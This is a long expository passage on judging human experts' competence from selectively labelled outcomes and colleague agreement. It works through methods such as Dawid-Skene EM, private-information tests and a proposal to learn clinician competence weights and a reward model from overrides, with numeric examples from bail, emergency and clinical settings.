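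Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, worked out exactly when this calculation is valid. The general formula, for cases with the same recorded facts, is:

P(misconduct) = Cov(released and commits misconduct, judge) / Cov(released, judge)

Random assignment alone does not make it correct. Unrecorded facts that make misconduct more likely must also be unrelated to how much the judges differ in their willingness to release. This condition holds if the records contain everything that predicts misconduct, or if private information changes every judge's chance of releasing a defendant by the same amount. It generally fails if some judges use private information better than others. An analyst trying to find out which experts have useful private information would therefore have to assume that the experts do not differ in this respect.

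The fourth method gives a range instead of an exact rate. At least 13 of Judge A's 100 defendants would commit misconduct if released, and at most 23 would if all 10 she detained are counted. Judge B's record gives a range of 6 to 46. Since both judges see similar defendants, the true rate must lie in both ranges, which leaves 13% to 23%. The third method's estimate of 23.3% is outside this range, so the data disprove that method's assumption in this case.

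Bounds can be useful even when an exact answer is available. Chen, Li and Mao took 10,459 loan applications with known outcomes, simulated ten loan officers and hid the outcomes of the applications the officers turned down. They trained software to predict which applicants would repay. Training with bounds gave more accurate predictions than training with the exact formula, even when the formula's assumption was true, perhaps because the ratio is hard to estimate.

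Earlier researchers took other shortcuts. Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) and Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) used a method called contraction. They started with defendants released by lenient judges, whose outcomes were therefore on record, and had an algorithm detain the riskiest until the release rate matched a stricter judge's. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2018, 2021) assumed a bad outcome wherever several decision-makers consistently rejected a case, which treats the experts' agreement as the truth.

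When only one expert has handled a type of case, her decisions can't be compared with anyone else's, and bounds can be too wide to be useful. In the bail data, bounds that ignored the random assignment of judges allowed anywhere from 0% to 98% of judges to be worse than the algorithm. Rambachan and colleagues narrow such bounds by limiting how much the unseen cases can differ from seen cases with the same recorded facts. For example, an analyst might assume that detained defendants are at most three times as likely to commit misconduct as released defendants with the same record.

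The analyst can also calculate how different the unseen cases would have to be to change the conclusion. Judge B released 60 defendants, and 6 committed misconduct. The algorithm would also release 60, including 45 whom she released, of whom 2 (4.4%) committed misconduct. For the algorithm to do as badly as she did, 4 of the other 15, whom she detained, would have to commit misconduct if released (27%). They would have to be six times as risky as the people she released with similar scores. Someone who finds that implausible can conclude that her overrides led to more misconduct, without knowing how the 15 would have behaved.

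Another option is to use a substitute for the missing outcome. If a doctor never tested a patient for a heart attack, the patient's later health may help indicate whether they had one. The substitute must be as accurate for untested patients as for tested ones, which is hard to check because the true outcome is missing for the untested.

Selective labels also make it harder to know how good the algorithm is. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) studies the best combinations of accuracy and fairness that any algorithm could achieve for two groups of people. For one common way of measuring both, they give a test for whether an existing algorithm could be among the best, given the possible values of the missing outcomes. If not, they construct a replacement that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever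 the missing outcomes are.

Locating the best combinations exactly requires assuming that people whose outcomes are seen are no different from others with the same recorded facts, which rules out useful private information. The work is preliminary and does not assess human experts, but it is relevant to them because an expert who beats a poor algorithm may not be very good.

### Testing for private information

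An expert can be less accurate than an algorithm and still know something useful. Suppose that 100 patients have identical records and 30 of them are seriously ill. An algorithm that uses only these records can only give each patient a 30% risk, and if it sends them all home, it will be right 70% of the time. A physician examines them and admits 60, of whom 27 are ill. Of the 40 she sends home, 3 are ill. She is right only 64% of the time, but she has divided the patients into a group with a 45% risk and a group with a 7.5% risk, which no algorithm could do from the records alone.

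*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this point with a simple model. The outcome is X + U + noise, where X is in the data and only the expert sees U. The algorithm predicts X. The expert notices only whether X and U are positive or negative, and predicts sign(X) + sign(U) plus her own noise, where sign is 1 for positive numbers and −1 for negative ones.

Suppose X and U follow bell curves with standard deviations of 3 and 1, and there is no noise. The average squared error is then 1 for the algorithm and about 5.6 for the expert. But if the algorithm also uses the expert's sign(U), its error falls to about 0.36. A system that ignored the expert because of her poor accuracy would lose this improvement.

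Alur and colleagues developed a test for this kind of information. The test pairs patients whose recorded facts are the same or nearly the same. For each pair, a computer swaps the expert's two decisions with 50% probability. It then counts the errors across all pairs and repeats the process many times. If the expert used nothing relevant beyond the record, the real decisions should have about as many errors as the shuffled ones. If the real decisions have fewer errors than almost all of the shuffled versions, the expert probably had private information.

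The researchers applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to the emergency departments of three hospitals with bleeding in the digestive tract. Physicians decided whether to admit each patient. The researchers counted a patient as needing admission if they required urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to come back within 30 days. They compared the physicians' decisions with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard risk score based on nine facts such as blood pressure and pulse.

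| | Patients admitted | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Admit if score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Admit if score is above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Admit if score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

Simple rules based on the score were more accurate than the physicians and, with a low cut-off, caught almost as many of the patients who needed admission. The physicians still passed the test easily. In 44 of 1,000 pairs of patients who matched on all nine facts, the physicians admitted only one patient and only one needed admission. They admitted the right one in 42 of those 44 pairs. The chance of this happening by luck is far below one in a thousand.

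The physicians may have asked about things the score leaves out, such as whether the patient was taking blood thinners. Their caution can't explain the result, because swapping decisions within a pair doesn't change the number of admissions. For the same reason, the result doesn't depend on how much worse a missed case is than a needless admission.

Alur and colleagues' test has a weakness when the decision can affect the outcome. A patient in a hospital bed may be more likely to get urgent treatment than an identical patient at home, and admission would then seem to predict a need for treatment even if the physician had no private information. The researchers point out that this problem is smaller because a specialist usually decides on the treatment, and because they could see when discharged patients came back. The test could also wrongly suggest private information if one of the three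 hospitals had sicker patients and admitted more of them.

The test would also be difficult to use on one physician at a time. Only 44 of the 1,000 pairs (2,000 patients) were informative, or about two for every 100 patients. With only 100 pairs, six were informative, and the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.061) even though the physicians were right in five of the six. A typical clinician's record would be too short, so a learning system would probably have to test groups of clinicians.

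Passing the test also doesn't mean that an expert's overrides do more good than harm. A bail judge might correctly sense that one defendant is dangerous but also detain several harmless people because of what she read in the news. She would have private information, but the algorithm would still do better without her. Angelova and colleagues' method measures the overall effect of her decisions, while the test can detect whether they contain useful information that the algorithm lacks.

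In a follow-up, *Distinguishing the Indistinguishable*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) proposed a way to extract the useful information in an expert's judgement. They first look for groups of cases that no algorithm of a given type can tell apart. Within each group, they measure how closely the expert's judgement tracks the outcome and give it influence only where it helps, so an expert can have a lot of influence on some cases and none on others.

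They tried this on chest X-rays, comparing eight algorithms with three radiologists at detecting a collapsed lung. Overall, the radiologists were about as accurate as the algorithms. But on the X-rays that all eight algorithms called positive, nearly 30% of the total, all three radiologists were significantly more accurate than the algorithms. On the remaining X-rays, they had no clear advantage over most of the algorithms. The radiologists saw only the images, so they had no private information about the patients and must have read some images better. But the "correct" answer for each image was the majority vote of five other radiologists, so the three may have done well partly because they make the same mistakes as their colleagues.

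## Estimating competence from agreement and a few verified cases

When no later event shows who was right, analysts often fall back on comparing experts with one another. Alur and colleagues, for example, scored their three radiologists against the majority vote of five others. Analysts can learn a surprising amount about an expert's competence from agreement with colleagues, even if nobody knows the correct answers. But experts can also score well by making the same mistakes as everyone else, so analysts need at least a few cases whose answers come from a better source.

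### Several experts, one set of cases

The simplest way to combine experts' opinions is a majority vote, which gives every expert the same influence. *Maximum likelihood estimation of observer error-rates using the EM algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) describes a better method, which treats the correct answers as unknown and gives each expert a separate error rate for each possible correct answer. For a yes-or-no question, these rates correspond to the expert's sensitivity and specificity.

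The problem is circular. If we knew the correct answers, we could count each expert's errors, and if we knew the error rates, we could work out how much each vote should count. The method starts with a rough guess at the answers, such as the majority vote, and then alternates between two steps:

1. Use the current error rates to calculate the probability of each possible answer in each case.
2. Use those probabilities to recalculate each expert's error rates and how common each answer is.

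It stops when the estimates no longer change. Statisticians call this procedure expectation-maximisation, or EM.

Suppose three readers have accuracies of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, whichever answer is correct, and that yes and no are equally likely beforehand. The first reader says yes and the other two say no. The first step gives:

P(yes) = (0.8 × 0.3 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.096 / 0.180 = 0.53

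So yes is slightly more likely than no, although two of the three readers said no. The result also depends on the prior odds. If only 10% of such cases were yes, the same votes would give an 11% probability of yes.

In the second step, the first reader gets credit for 0.53 of a correct answer in this case, and the other two get 0.47 each. Each reader's new accuracy is the average of their credits over all the cases. When the model estimates sensitivity and specificity separately, the first reader's vote counts as 0.53 of a detected case and 0.47 of a false alarm.

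It may seem odd that this can work without any correct answers. The information comes from how often each pair of readers agrees. If their errors are independent, the three readers above will agree in 62% of cases (first and second), 56% (first and third) and 54% (second and third). Let s be a reader's margin over guessing, defined as twice the accuracy minus 1. For any pair, twice the agreement rate minus 1 equals the product of their two margins, which gives 0.24, 0.12 and 0.08. The first reader's margin then follows:

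s² = (0.24 × 0.12) / 0.08 = 0.36, so s = 0.6 and the accuracy is 0.8

Two readers would not be enough, because they provide only one agreement rate from which to estimate two unknown accuracies. Even with three readers, accuracies of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 would produce the same agreement rates as 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, so the analyst must also assume that the readers usually do better than guessing.

A few trusted answers can replace that last assumption. *HERO* (2026), a method for evaluating the output of AI models, estimates each labeller's sensitivity and specificity from past data in which only some cases have trusted answers. It then applies these estimates to new cases that have none. If all the labellers are equally accurate, the method reduces to counting votes.

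Other extensions allow for the difficulty of each case. In *Whose vote should count more* (2009), Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues make the probability of a correct answer depend on the reader's ability multiplied by the ease of the case:

P(correct) = σ(ability × ease)

σ is the function that turned score differences into probabilities in the Bradley-Terry model. A reader with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time on a case with an ease of 1, but only 60% of the time on one with an ease of 0.2. An error on a case that everyone finds hard therefore lowers a reader's estimated ability less than an error on an easy case.

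### Comparing experts who never see the same patient

In most clinics, one clinician decides about each patient, so there are no votes to compare. *Who Is a Better Decision Maker?* (Geva and Saar-Tsechansky, 2021) ranks experts in this situation using only their past decisions. To score an expert, the method trains a separate model on each colleague's decisions to predict what that colleague would decide. The models then vote on the expert's cases. The expert's score is higher if her decisions match the vote, and a match or mismatch counts for more when the models are confident.

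The table shows a simplified version of the calculation for two experts. Each has five patients for whom the models' average predictions are the same. The weight is 0 when the models are evenly split and rises to 1 when they are certain.

| Predicted chance that colleagues would start the drug | Weight | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.9 | Starts | Refers |
| 90% | 0.8 | Starts | Refers |
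| 15% | 0.7 | Refers | Refers |
| 60% | 0.2 | Refers | Starts |
| 55% | 0.1 | Refers | Starts |
| Plain agreement | | 60% | 60% |
| Weighted agreement | | 89% | 37% |

Both experts agree with the models' vote in three of the five cases. Expert 1 disagrees only where the vote is close, while Expert 2 disagrees in the two clearest cases.

The models can be more accurate than the fallible people they learn from. Suppose all patients of a certain kind should get a drug, but a colleague starts it for only 70% of them because she is sometimes tired or distracted. A model trained on her decisions will predict "start" for all of them, since that is her more likely decision, and will be right every time. Random errors cancel out like this, but systematic ones do not. If she wrongly refuses the drug to 70% of patients over 80, the model will predict refusal for all of them.

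The predictions also depend on colleagues having treated similar patients. If one clinician sees all the patients with kidney failure, the models of her colleagues' decisions must predict what those colleagues would do for a kind of patient they have never treated. A model can make these predictions with high confidence, and the clinician's score will then depend on comparisons that mean very little.

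Geva and Saar-Tsechansky report that their rankings were comparable to or better than those from the best alternative in every setting they tried. They had tested an earlier version of the method (2016) on one dataset representing real expert decisions and two public datasets, and its advantage was greatest where the evaluation was hardest. But a ranking shows only who is better than whom, so the best of ten poor clinicians would still come first.

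### From agreement scores to accuracy

A learning system that sets competence weights needs to know how often an expert is right, but the agreement rate alone does not show this. Suppose an expert agrees with her colleagues' models in 70% of cases and her errors are independent of theirs. She must be right 90% of the time if the models are right 75% of the time, but only about 72% of the time if they are right 95% of the time.

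*A Machine Learning Framework for Assessing Experts' Decision Quality* (Dong, Saar-Tsechansky and Geva, 2025) presents MDE-HYB, a method that converts agreement scores into accuracies using a few cases whose correct answers are known. The method creates synthetic experts whose accuracy the analyst sets in advance, calculates an agreement score for each, and uses the results to map scores to accuracies. It then looks up each real expert's score on this map and combines the result with that expert's record on the verified cases.

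Suppose, for simplicity, that the score is plain agreement and that the colleagues' models are right 75% of the time. Synthetic experts with accuracies of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% will then agree with the models in 55%, 60%, 65% and 70% of cases. A real expert who agrees in 62.5% of cases falls halfway between the synthetic experts with accuracies of 70% and 80%, so the map gives her an estimated accuracy of 75%. Because 5 points of agreement correspond to 10 points of accuracy, the map doubles any sampling error. With 400 cases, the estimate of 75% would have a standard error of about 5 points.

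Suppose 20 of her cases have been verified and she was right in 19 of them, or 95%. If her true accuracy is near 80%, a count based on 20 cases has a standard error of about 9 points. Weighting the two estimates by their precision gives about 80%, much closer to the estimate from agreement than to the count. With several hundred verified cases, the count would dominate. There are other ways to combine the estimates, but any sensible method will rely heavily on agreement when verified cases are scarce, so flaws in agreement as a measure of accuracy will also affect the combined estimate.

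Dong and colleagues tested the method on semi-synthetic data based on public datasets and on data containing the decisions of real workers. *Picking the Right Doctor?*, an account by Texas McCombs, the business school where Saar-Tsechansky works, mentions sales tax audits, where the task is to spot fraudulent claims, and an experiment in which people judged whether film reviews were positive or negative.

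According to Texas McCombs, MDE-HYB matched or beat the best existing methods in every setting, with errors up to 95% lower. In a test of choosing a doctor by past diagnoses, it assessed misdiagnosis rates 41% more accurately than another algorithm. Both figures are relative, and the 95% is the best case. If "41% more accurately" means with 41% less error, the error might have fallen from 10 percentage points to about 6, or from 1 point to about 0.6. Only the larger drop would do much to change how far a system should trust a doctor.

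The tests are encouraging, but their conditions are very different from those in a clinic. A person judging film reviews has the same full text as the model, whereas a physician can examine the patient and the model has only the patient's record. Saar-Tsechansky says that accuracy may vary between contexts and hopes that others will test the method in practice.

### Panels, planted cases and chart reviews

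Outcomes often can't supply the verified cases. One alternative is to have a panel of experts judge a sample of cases again. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes such a procedure for building an answer key to calibrate AI judges. Senior experts first write the standards, and a largely separate group of experienced raters applies them. When raters disagree about a case, a senior expert decides, and the pattern of disagreements helps improve the instructions. A larger group decides cases of persistent disagreement, by majority vote if necessary.

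Panels are expensive, and as Helzner points out, the key depends on which experts the organisers ask. Errors in the key also affect the scores. Suppose a panel is right 90% of the time and its errors are independent of the experts' errors. An expert who is right in 90% of cases will match the panel in 82% of them, and one who is right in 70% will match it in 66%. Both look worse than they are, and the gap between them shrinks from 20 points to 16. An expert who trained with the panel's members and shares their habits will instead get a score that is too high.

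A second way to get verified cases is to plant cases with known answers among an expert's ordinary work. This is practical in radiology, where a hospital can add old scans whose answers are known from later tests. If experts are right 85% of the time on average, and their true accuracy has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, about 50 planted cases per expert are enough for a reliability of 0.5, by the same formula as for complication rates. With 20 cases, the reliability is only 0.28. A clinic can't plant invented patients so easily, and written test cases leave out what a clinician might learn from an examination.

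The verified cases should be a random sample of the expert's work, whatever their source. Hospitals tend to look most closely at cases that ended badly or led to a complaint. An expert's accuracy on those cases will understate her overall accuracy, and a method that uses them to set the scale of its estimates will underrate every expert.

The obvious way to check overrides is a chart review, in which other clinicians read the record and judge whether the override was appropriate. The reviews that Poly and colleagues collected gave results too varied to provide a typical figure, so a learning system needs reviews of its own alerts and clinicians.

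Chart reviewers, like a learning system, see only the record. If a clinician rejected a drug because the patient looked too confused to take it safely, but did not record this, the override will look inappropriate. Knowing the outcome can also sway reviewers. An organiser can reduce that problem by hiding the outcome, and can reduce favouritism by hiding the clinician's name, but cannot recover a reason that nobody recorded.

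### How far reviewers agree

If two reviewers read the same charts and reach different verdicts, at least one of them is a poor source of verified cases. Researchers usually measure agreement with a statistic called kappa, which subtracts the agreement that would occur by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Kappa can look strange when nearly all the verdicts are the same. The table shows two sets of 100 overrides, each judged by two reviewers who agree 90% of the time.

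| | Mostly appropriate | Evenly mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Both say appropriate | 90 | 45 |
| Both say inappropriate | 0 | 45 |
| Only the first says inappropriate | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second says inappropriate | 5 | 5 |
| Observed agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Kappa | −0.05 | 0.80 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.89 | 0.80 |

In *Think Like a Doctor* (2026), three physicians compared simulated patients in 41 scenarios. Kappa was −0.06 despite substantial raw agreement, because most of the preferences went the same way. *Think Like a Doctor* therefore also reports AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and is less sensitive to this imbalance.

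AC1 fairly summarizes how often reviewers agree, but the low kappa is a useful warning for anyone trying to identify bad overrides. In the first column of the table, the reviewers never agreed that an override was inappropriate, so an expert's record of "inappropriate" overrides would depend entirely on who reviewed her charts.

The physicians also disagreed partly because one of them, a specialist in digestive diseases, rated 22 of the 41 scenarios as "comparable", mostly outside his or her field. Agreement was much higher on the other 19. Counting "comparable" as a verdict when a reviewer chose it out of politeness makes the reviewers look more divided than they are. A reviewer's competence also varies with the type of case, so a review should match reviewers to their specialties and let them decline to judge.

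### When experts make the same mistakes

All the methods so far, from Dawid and Skene's model to the conversion of scores into accuracies, work properly only if experts' errors are independent given the correct answer, and often they aren't. Suppose that, of the three readers with accuracies of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the two weaker ones trained at the same hospital and learned the same bad habits, so that both are wrong in 20% of cases instead of the 12% expected if their errors were independent. Each is still as accurate as before, but they now agree with each other in 70% of cases instead of 54%.

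| | True accuracy | Estimate with independent errors | Estimate with shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader 1 | 80% | 80% | 63% |
| Reader 2 | 70% | 70% | 95% |
| Reader 3 | 60% | 60% | 72% |

The method now ranks the best reader last. It cannot detect that Readers 2 and 3 agree because of their shared training, so it rates them both as good and counts Reader 1 as wrong whenever she contradicts them.

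Adding more readers may not help. Suppose every reader is right 80% of the time, but a misleading feature fools all of them in 10% of cases. If their errors were independent, a majority of 11 readers would be right about 99% of the time. Because they share this mistake, no majority, however large the group, can be right more than 90% of the time. The method also counts the cases that fooled everyone as cases everyone got right, so its estimate of each reader's accuracy will settle near 90% instead of 80%.

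Experts can share mistakes for several reasons. *Automating Data Annotation under Strategic Human Agents* (2024) gives examples from lending and admissions, including an experiment by Brock and De Haas with over 300 Turkish loan officers, who were biased against female applicants even when the women's profiles were identical to men's. Past decisions can also perpetuate a mistake. If a bank has approved few women, its officers have had little chance to learn which women repay, so they stay cautious and the bank continues to approve few women. This is another case of the selective-labels problem, but here the missing outcomes affect the experts' own learning as well as the analyst's data.

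The doctors whom Abaluck and colleagues studied scanned too few patients with a history of prostate cancer, and models trained on their decisions would do the same. A doctor who had correctly learned to scan these patients more often would get a lower agreement score. In a practice staffed mostly by clinicians like Clinician B, he would score high because his referrals matched the majority vote, while Clinician A would look like the outlier.

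The software can also make experts agree. If every clinician sees the same recommendation, those who accept it by reflex, like Clinician C, will agree with each other whether or not the recommendation is right. An agreement score would then measure deference to the software. It would be safer to train the colleagues' models on decisions made before the software was introduced, or on cases where clinicians committed to a decision before seeing its advice.

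### The expert who knows something the others don't

The opposite error is to mistake private information for incompetence. Suppose a physician handles 100 patients and disagrees with her colleagues' models in 20 cases because of something she noticed at the bedside. She is right in 17 of those cases, and the models are right in the other 3. She and the models agree in the remaining 80 cases and are right in 78 of them.

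| | Physician | Colleague who always matches the models |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the models | 80% | 100% |
| Correct decisions | 95% | 81% |

Ranking by agreement puts the colleague first, although the physician makes about a quarter as many mistakes. Weighting by confidence may make this worse. If the record strongly favours one decision and the physician has an unrecorded reason to choose the other, she will lose the most points in the cases where her information was most valuable.

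Geva and Saar-Tsechansky acknowledge that experts may use information that is unavailable to later evaluators. If this information causes only small, scattered departures from the vote, all experts' scores will drop by a few points and the ranking may stay the same. The error is greatest when one expert has much better information than the rest.

Verified cases can correct the mistake, but only if there are enough of them and they carry enough weight. In the earlier illustration, an expert who got 19 of 20 verified cases right still received an estimate of about 80%, because her agreement score mapped to 75%. That estimate is reasonable if the map is right on average, but it is too low for an expert whose private information makes the map systematically underrate her. When an expert does much better on verified cases than her agreement score predicts, the analyst should verify more of her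 cases before averaging the two estimates. Alur and colleagues' test for private information can also help if outcomes are available for enough cases.

### When consistency deserves trust

Experts can agree because of knowledge or shared error, so a learning system must decide when to rely on their agreement. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) proposes relying on it only in cases where experts nearly always make the same decision. This approach does not require overall consistency, which research on experts suggests is rare.

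The researchers studied a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which receives over 15,000 calls a year. Call workers decide which reports to investigate, and the county learns whether a child was placed outside the home within two years only for the reports that were investigated. The data covered 83,311 reports about 47,305 children. The researchers trained a model to predict the call workers' decisions, and wherever it gave an investigation less than a 5% chance, they filled in the missing outcome as "no placement".

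With the real outcomes, this made no difference to overall performance, probably because the model could rarely predict with confidence that workers would dismiss a report. It helped a great deal in a partly simulated version, but the researchers had made every confident dismissal in that version correct. The simulation therefore shows how much a system can gain if consistent experts are right, but it doesn't test whether they are right.

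De-Arteaga and colleagues give bail as an example of expert consistency, since all judges will detain a defendant whom the law makes ineligible for release. But those judges agree because they follow the same rule, so their agreement is no evidence about what the defendant would do if released. Similarly, everyone in a clinic may refer a certain kind of patient because the insurer requires it. A system that treated this agreement as medical consensus would learn the insurer's rule as if it were good medicine.

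A further difficulty is that predictable decisions may come from a single person. If one clinician sees nearly all the patients with a rare condition and always refers them, a model will predict referral with great confidence, although only one opinion lies behind it. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, address this by calculating how much a prediction would change if each expert's decisions counted slightly more in training. They rank the experts by the size of their influence on the prediction and calculate:

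centre of mass = Σ (rank × influence) / Σ influence

With four experts of equal influence, the result is 2.5. If one expert has 90% of the influence and the others have 5%, 3% and 2%, it is about 1.2. A low value indicates that the apparent consensus comes from only one or two people. The method does not support conclusions about cases where predictions are uncertain, because the experts may be consistent in ways the model has not learned.

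The resulting system learns from the experts where several appear to agree, and from recorded outcomes everywhere else. This can help even when outcomes are complete, because the recorded outcome may be too narrow. For example, a child may be at serious risk and benefit from a social worker's visit without ever being removed from home. The researchers found cases that call workers treated as high-risk but that a model trained on placements did not fully recognise. Their approach significantly improved precision for those cases.

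Consistency may also reflect shared false beliefs or biases. Existing data can't show whether it does unless the recorded outcome captures everything the experts are trying to achieve. One possible check is whether the consistent decisions treat demographic groups differently. A difference would be a reason for concern, though it could also reflect a real difference in need, and equal treatment would not rule out a mistake that affects every group.

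New data could help show how often experts are wrong when they agree. Suppose clinicians almost always refuse a drug to a certain kind of patient, and a hospital has an independent way to find out whether each refusal was right. If it checked 60 of these refusals at random and found no mistakes, it could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 20 were wrong. For the hotline, the county could similarly investigate a random sample of the reports that call workers would all dismiss. This would cost money and intrude on families who may have done nothing wrong, but without it the county's only evidence that the call workers were right would be their agreement.

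## Learning competence and the reward model together from overrides

Investigating a random sample of cases costs money, whereas clinicians produce overrides every day as part of their work. Singh and colleagues, who created the example of Clinicians A, B and C, propose learning the reward model and each clinician's competence from those overrides at the same time. The system could use the best treatments to identify competent clinicians, or competent clinicians' choices to identify the best treatments, but it is given neither at the start. Dawid and Skene's method for combining votes has a similar starting point.

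The April 2026 proposal reports no test of the method on real or simulated overrides, and no test seems to have been published by October 2026. But some of its claims can be checked with algebra, and other researchers have tested similar methods on robots, games and text.

### Five reasons for an override

Singh and colleagues sort overrides by cause, because a system should learn something different from each.

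| Cause of the override | What the system should change |
|---|---|
| The clinician knows something that the record lacks | The description of the patient, by adding the missing facts |
| The clinician disagrees on medical grounds | The reward model, at full weight |
| The clinician lacks the time or the means | Neither model |
| The clinic's rules or payment contract favour another action | The part of the reward model that depends on the organisation |
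| The clinician lacks the skill | The competence estimate at full weight, and the reward model at reduced weight |

Clinicians rarely record a useful reason for an override, so a third model estimates the probability of each possible cause. It uses what the clinician did instead, how often the clinician has overridden similar advice, what colleagues did and any reason given. A changed dose suggests a medical disagreement or an unrecorded fact, while a referral in place of a drug suggests a clinic rule or a lack of skill. If 85% of highly competent clinicians accept a recommendation that one clinician rejects, the model assigns more probability to a lack of skill. Because the model gives a probability for each cause, one override can affect several parts of the system.

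Like an agreement score, the comparison with colleagues can make private information look like a lack of skill. The guess also depends on the reward model and the competence estimates, which in turn depend on the guess. Singh and colleagues acknowledge they have not shown that three models linked this way will converge. They suggest updating the third model less often than the other two and starting it with some hand-labelled overrides.

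### Two models trained in turn

The system gives each clinician a competence between 0 and 1, written κ (kappa, but unrelated to the agreement statistic of that name). There is a separate value for each field of medicine, and it can change over time. A nurse practitioner might have 0.8 for high blood pressure and 0.2 for heart failure, and the second figure might rise as he gains experience. Competence then determines beta, the parameter for how consistently a person chooses the better action:

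β(κ) = β₀ + β₁ × κ

β₀ is above zero, so even the least competent clinician has some influence, and β₁ determines how much competence adds. Beta then enters the Bradley-Terry formula, which here gives the probability that a clinician prefers an alternative to the recommendation. The scores R in that formula depend on the patient and on the payment contract. To learn the scores and the competence values, the system uses two objectives, each a sum over all recorded responses:

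reward objective = Σ β(κ) × log P(response, given R)

competence objective = Σ log P(response, given κ and R)

Singh and colleagues call these loss functions, but as written, higher values are better. The system alternates between them:

1. It holds the reward model fixed and sets each clinician's competence according to how well the reward model predicts that clinician's responses.
2. It holds the competence values fixed and retrains the reward model, giving more weight to responses from clinicians with a high beta.

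The proposed schedule updates competence estimates weekly, the reward model monthly, and everything jointly each quarter. For the first four to eight weeks, the software bases its recommendations on clinical guidelines and gives all overrides equal weight. Each clinician's starting competence estimate is a weak assumption based on credentials, years of experience and specialty, which the data can quickly replace. Singh and colleagues expect a clinician with 200 patients to respond to 400 to 600 recommendations a week, so a starting estimate weighted as 20 observations would soon have little influence.

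They also split competence into whether the clinician can carry out an action safely and whether the clinician's usual practice aims at the best outcome for patients. A physician who could start the heart failure drug but works in a clinic that always refers would score high on the first part and low on the second. The formula for beta takes only one number, so a developer would have to decide how to combine the two scores.

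Singh and colleagues reason that once the reward model is right, any overrides it can't explain must come mainly from a lack of competence. But good overrides based on private information would be just as hard for the model to explain.

### When a competent minority can outweigh the majority

In the main example, 35 of a practice's 50 clinicians (70%) are like Clinician B, with κ of about 0.2, and refer heart failure patients instead of starting the SGLT2 inhibitor. The other 30% accept the system's recommendation to start it, which is correct. When all clinicians are weighted equally, the system drops this correct recommendation. Singh and colleagues call this suppression bias and claim that competence weights prevent it.

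Whether they do depends on β₀ and β₁, for which the proposal gives no values. The following calculation is not in the proposal, and it assumes a competence of 0.9 for the 30% who accept. If beta only multiplies each clinician's vote, the drug wins when:

0.3 × (β₀ + 0.9β₁) > 0.7 × (β₀ + 0.2β₁)

0.13β₁ > 0.4β₀

β₁ > 3.1β₀

The proposal can also be read as using beta twice, once to multiply the vote and once inside the preference formula. Let D be the drug's score minus the score for referral, and let H and L be the betas of the high- and low-competence groups. The reward objective is then:

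0.3 × H × log σ(H × D) + 0.7 × L × log σ(−L × D)

This curve has a single peak, so the drug gets the higher score whenever the curve slopes upwards at D = 0. The slope there is (0.3H² − 0.7L²) / 2, which is positive when H/L is above √(7/3), or about 1.53. Substituting the two betas gives:

β₀ + 0.9β₁ > 1.53 × (β₀ + 0.2β₁)

β₁ > 0.9β₀

The table shows the result for three values of β₁, with β₀ set to 1.

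| β₁ | Beta of the 30% | Beta of the 70% | Winner if beta counts once | Winner if beta counts twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.45 | 1.1 | Referral | Referral |
| 2 | 2.8 | 1.4 | Referral | Drug |
| 4 | 4.6 | 1.8 | Drug | Drug |

The weights therefore solve the problem only if they are steep enough. Counting beta twice helps, because a clinician with twice the beta then has about four times the influence. But it also gives that extra influence to clinicians whose competence the system has overestimated. If beta appears only inside the formula and doesn't multiply the vote, the threshold goes back to 3.1.

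However large β₁ is, one clinician with competence 0.9 can never count for more than 4.5 (0.9/0.2) clinicians with competence 0.2. So if beta counts once, the majority will always outweigh a competent minority smaller than about 18%.

### How the majority comes to look competent

So far, the calculation has treated the competence values as known, but the system has to estimate them from the same overrides. Suppose it starts by giving everyone a beta of 1. The reward model then learns the majority's view and predicts a referral with a probability of 70%. Next, the system rates clinicians by how well this model predicts their choices. The model predicts referrals fairly well and drug starts poorly, so the system rates the majority who refer as competent and the minority who start the drug as not competent.

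If each clinician always makes the same choice, the best-fitting competence is 1 for those who refer and 0 for those who start the drug. With β₀ = 1 and β₁ = 4, the majority, who refer, now have a beta of 5, and the minority have a beta of 1. The same slope was steep enough to give the right answer when the competence values were correct. Here it increases referral's lead in the weighted vote from 2.3:1 to almost 12:1, and further rounds do not reverse it.

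If the reward model started from the guidelines, which favour the drug, the system would instead rate the minority as competent, and the drug would win the weighted vote by 1.5 to 0.7. The same overrides can therefore support either conclusion, depending on the reward model's starting point.

A more thorough search for the best fit would not help, because the wrong answer fits the choices better. With beta inside the preference formula and the other parameters at their best-fitting values, the model that wrongly favours referral gives the observed choices a geometric mean probability of about 71%. The model that favours the drug gives them about 52%, hardly better than a coin flip.

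Starting from the guidelines also has a drawback, because competence then means agreement with them. A clinician who departs from the guidelines for a good reason looks incompetent, while clinician C, who accepts almost everything, looks excellent. Singh and colleagues recognise the problem with clinicians like C and suggest keeping beta low at first and looking for people whose responses hardly vary. *E³mo-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI models understand emotions, also learns its annotators' reliability together with the scores. It describes the result as a model's estimate rather than an independent measure of accuracy, a description that would also suit κ.

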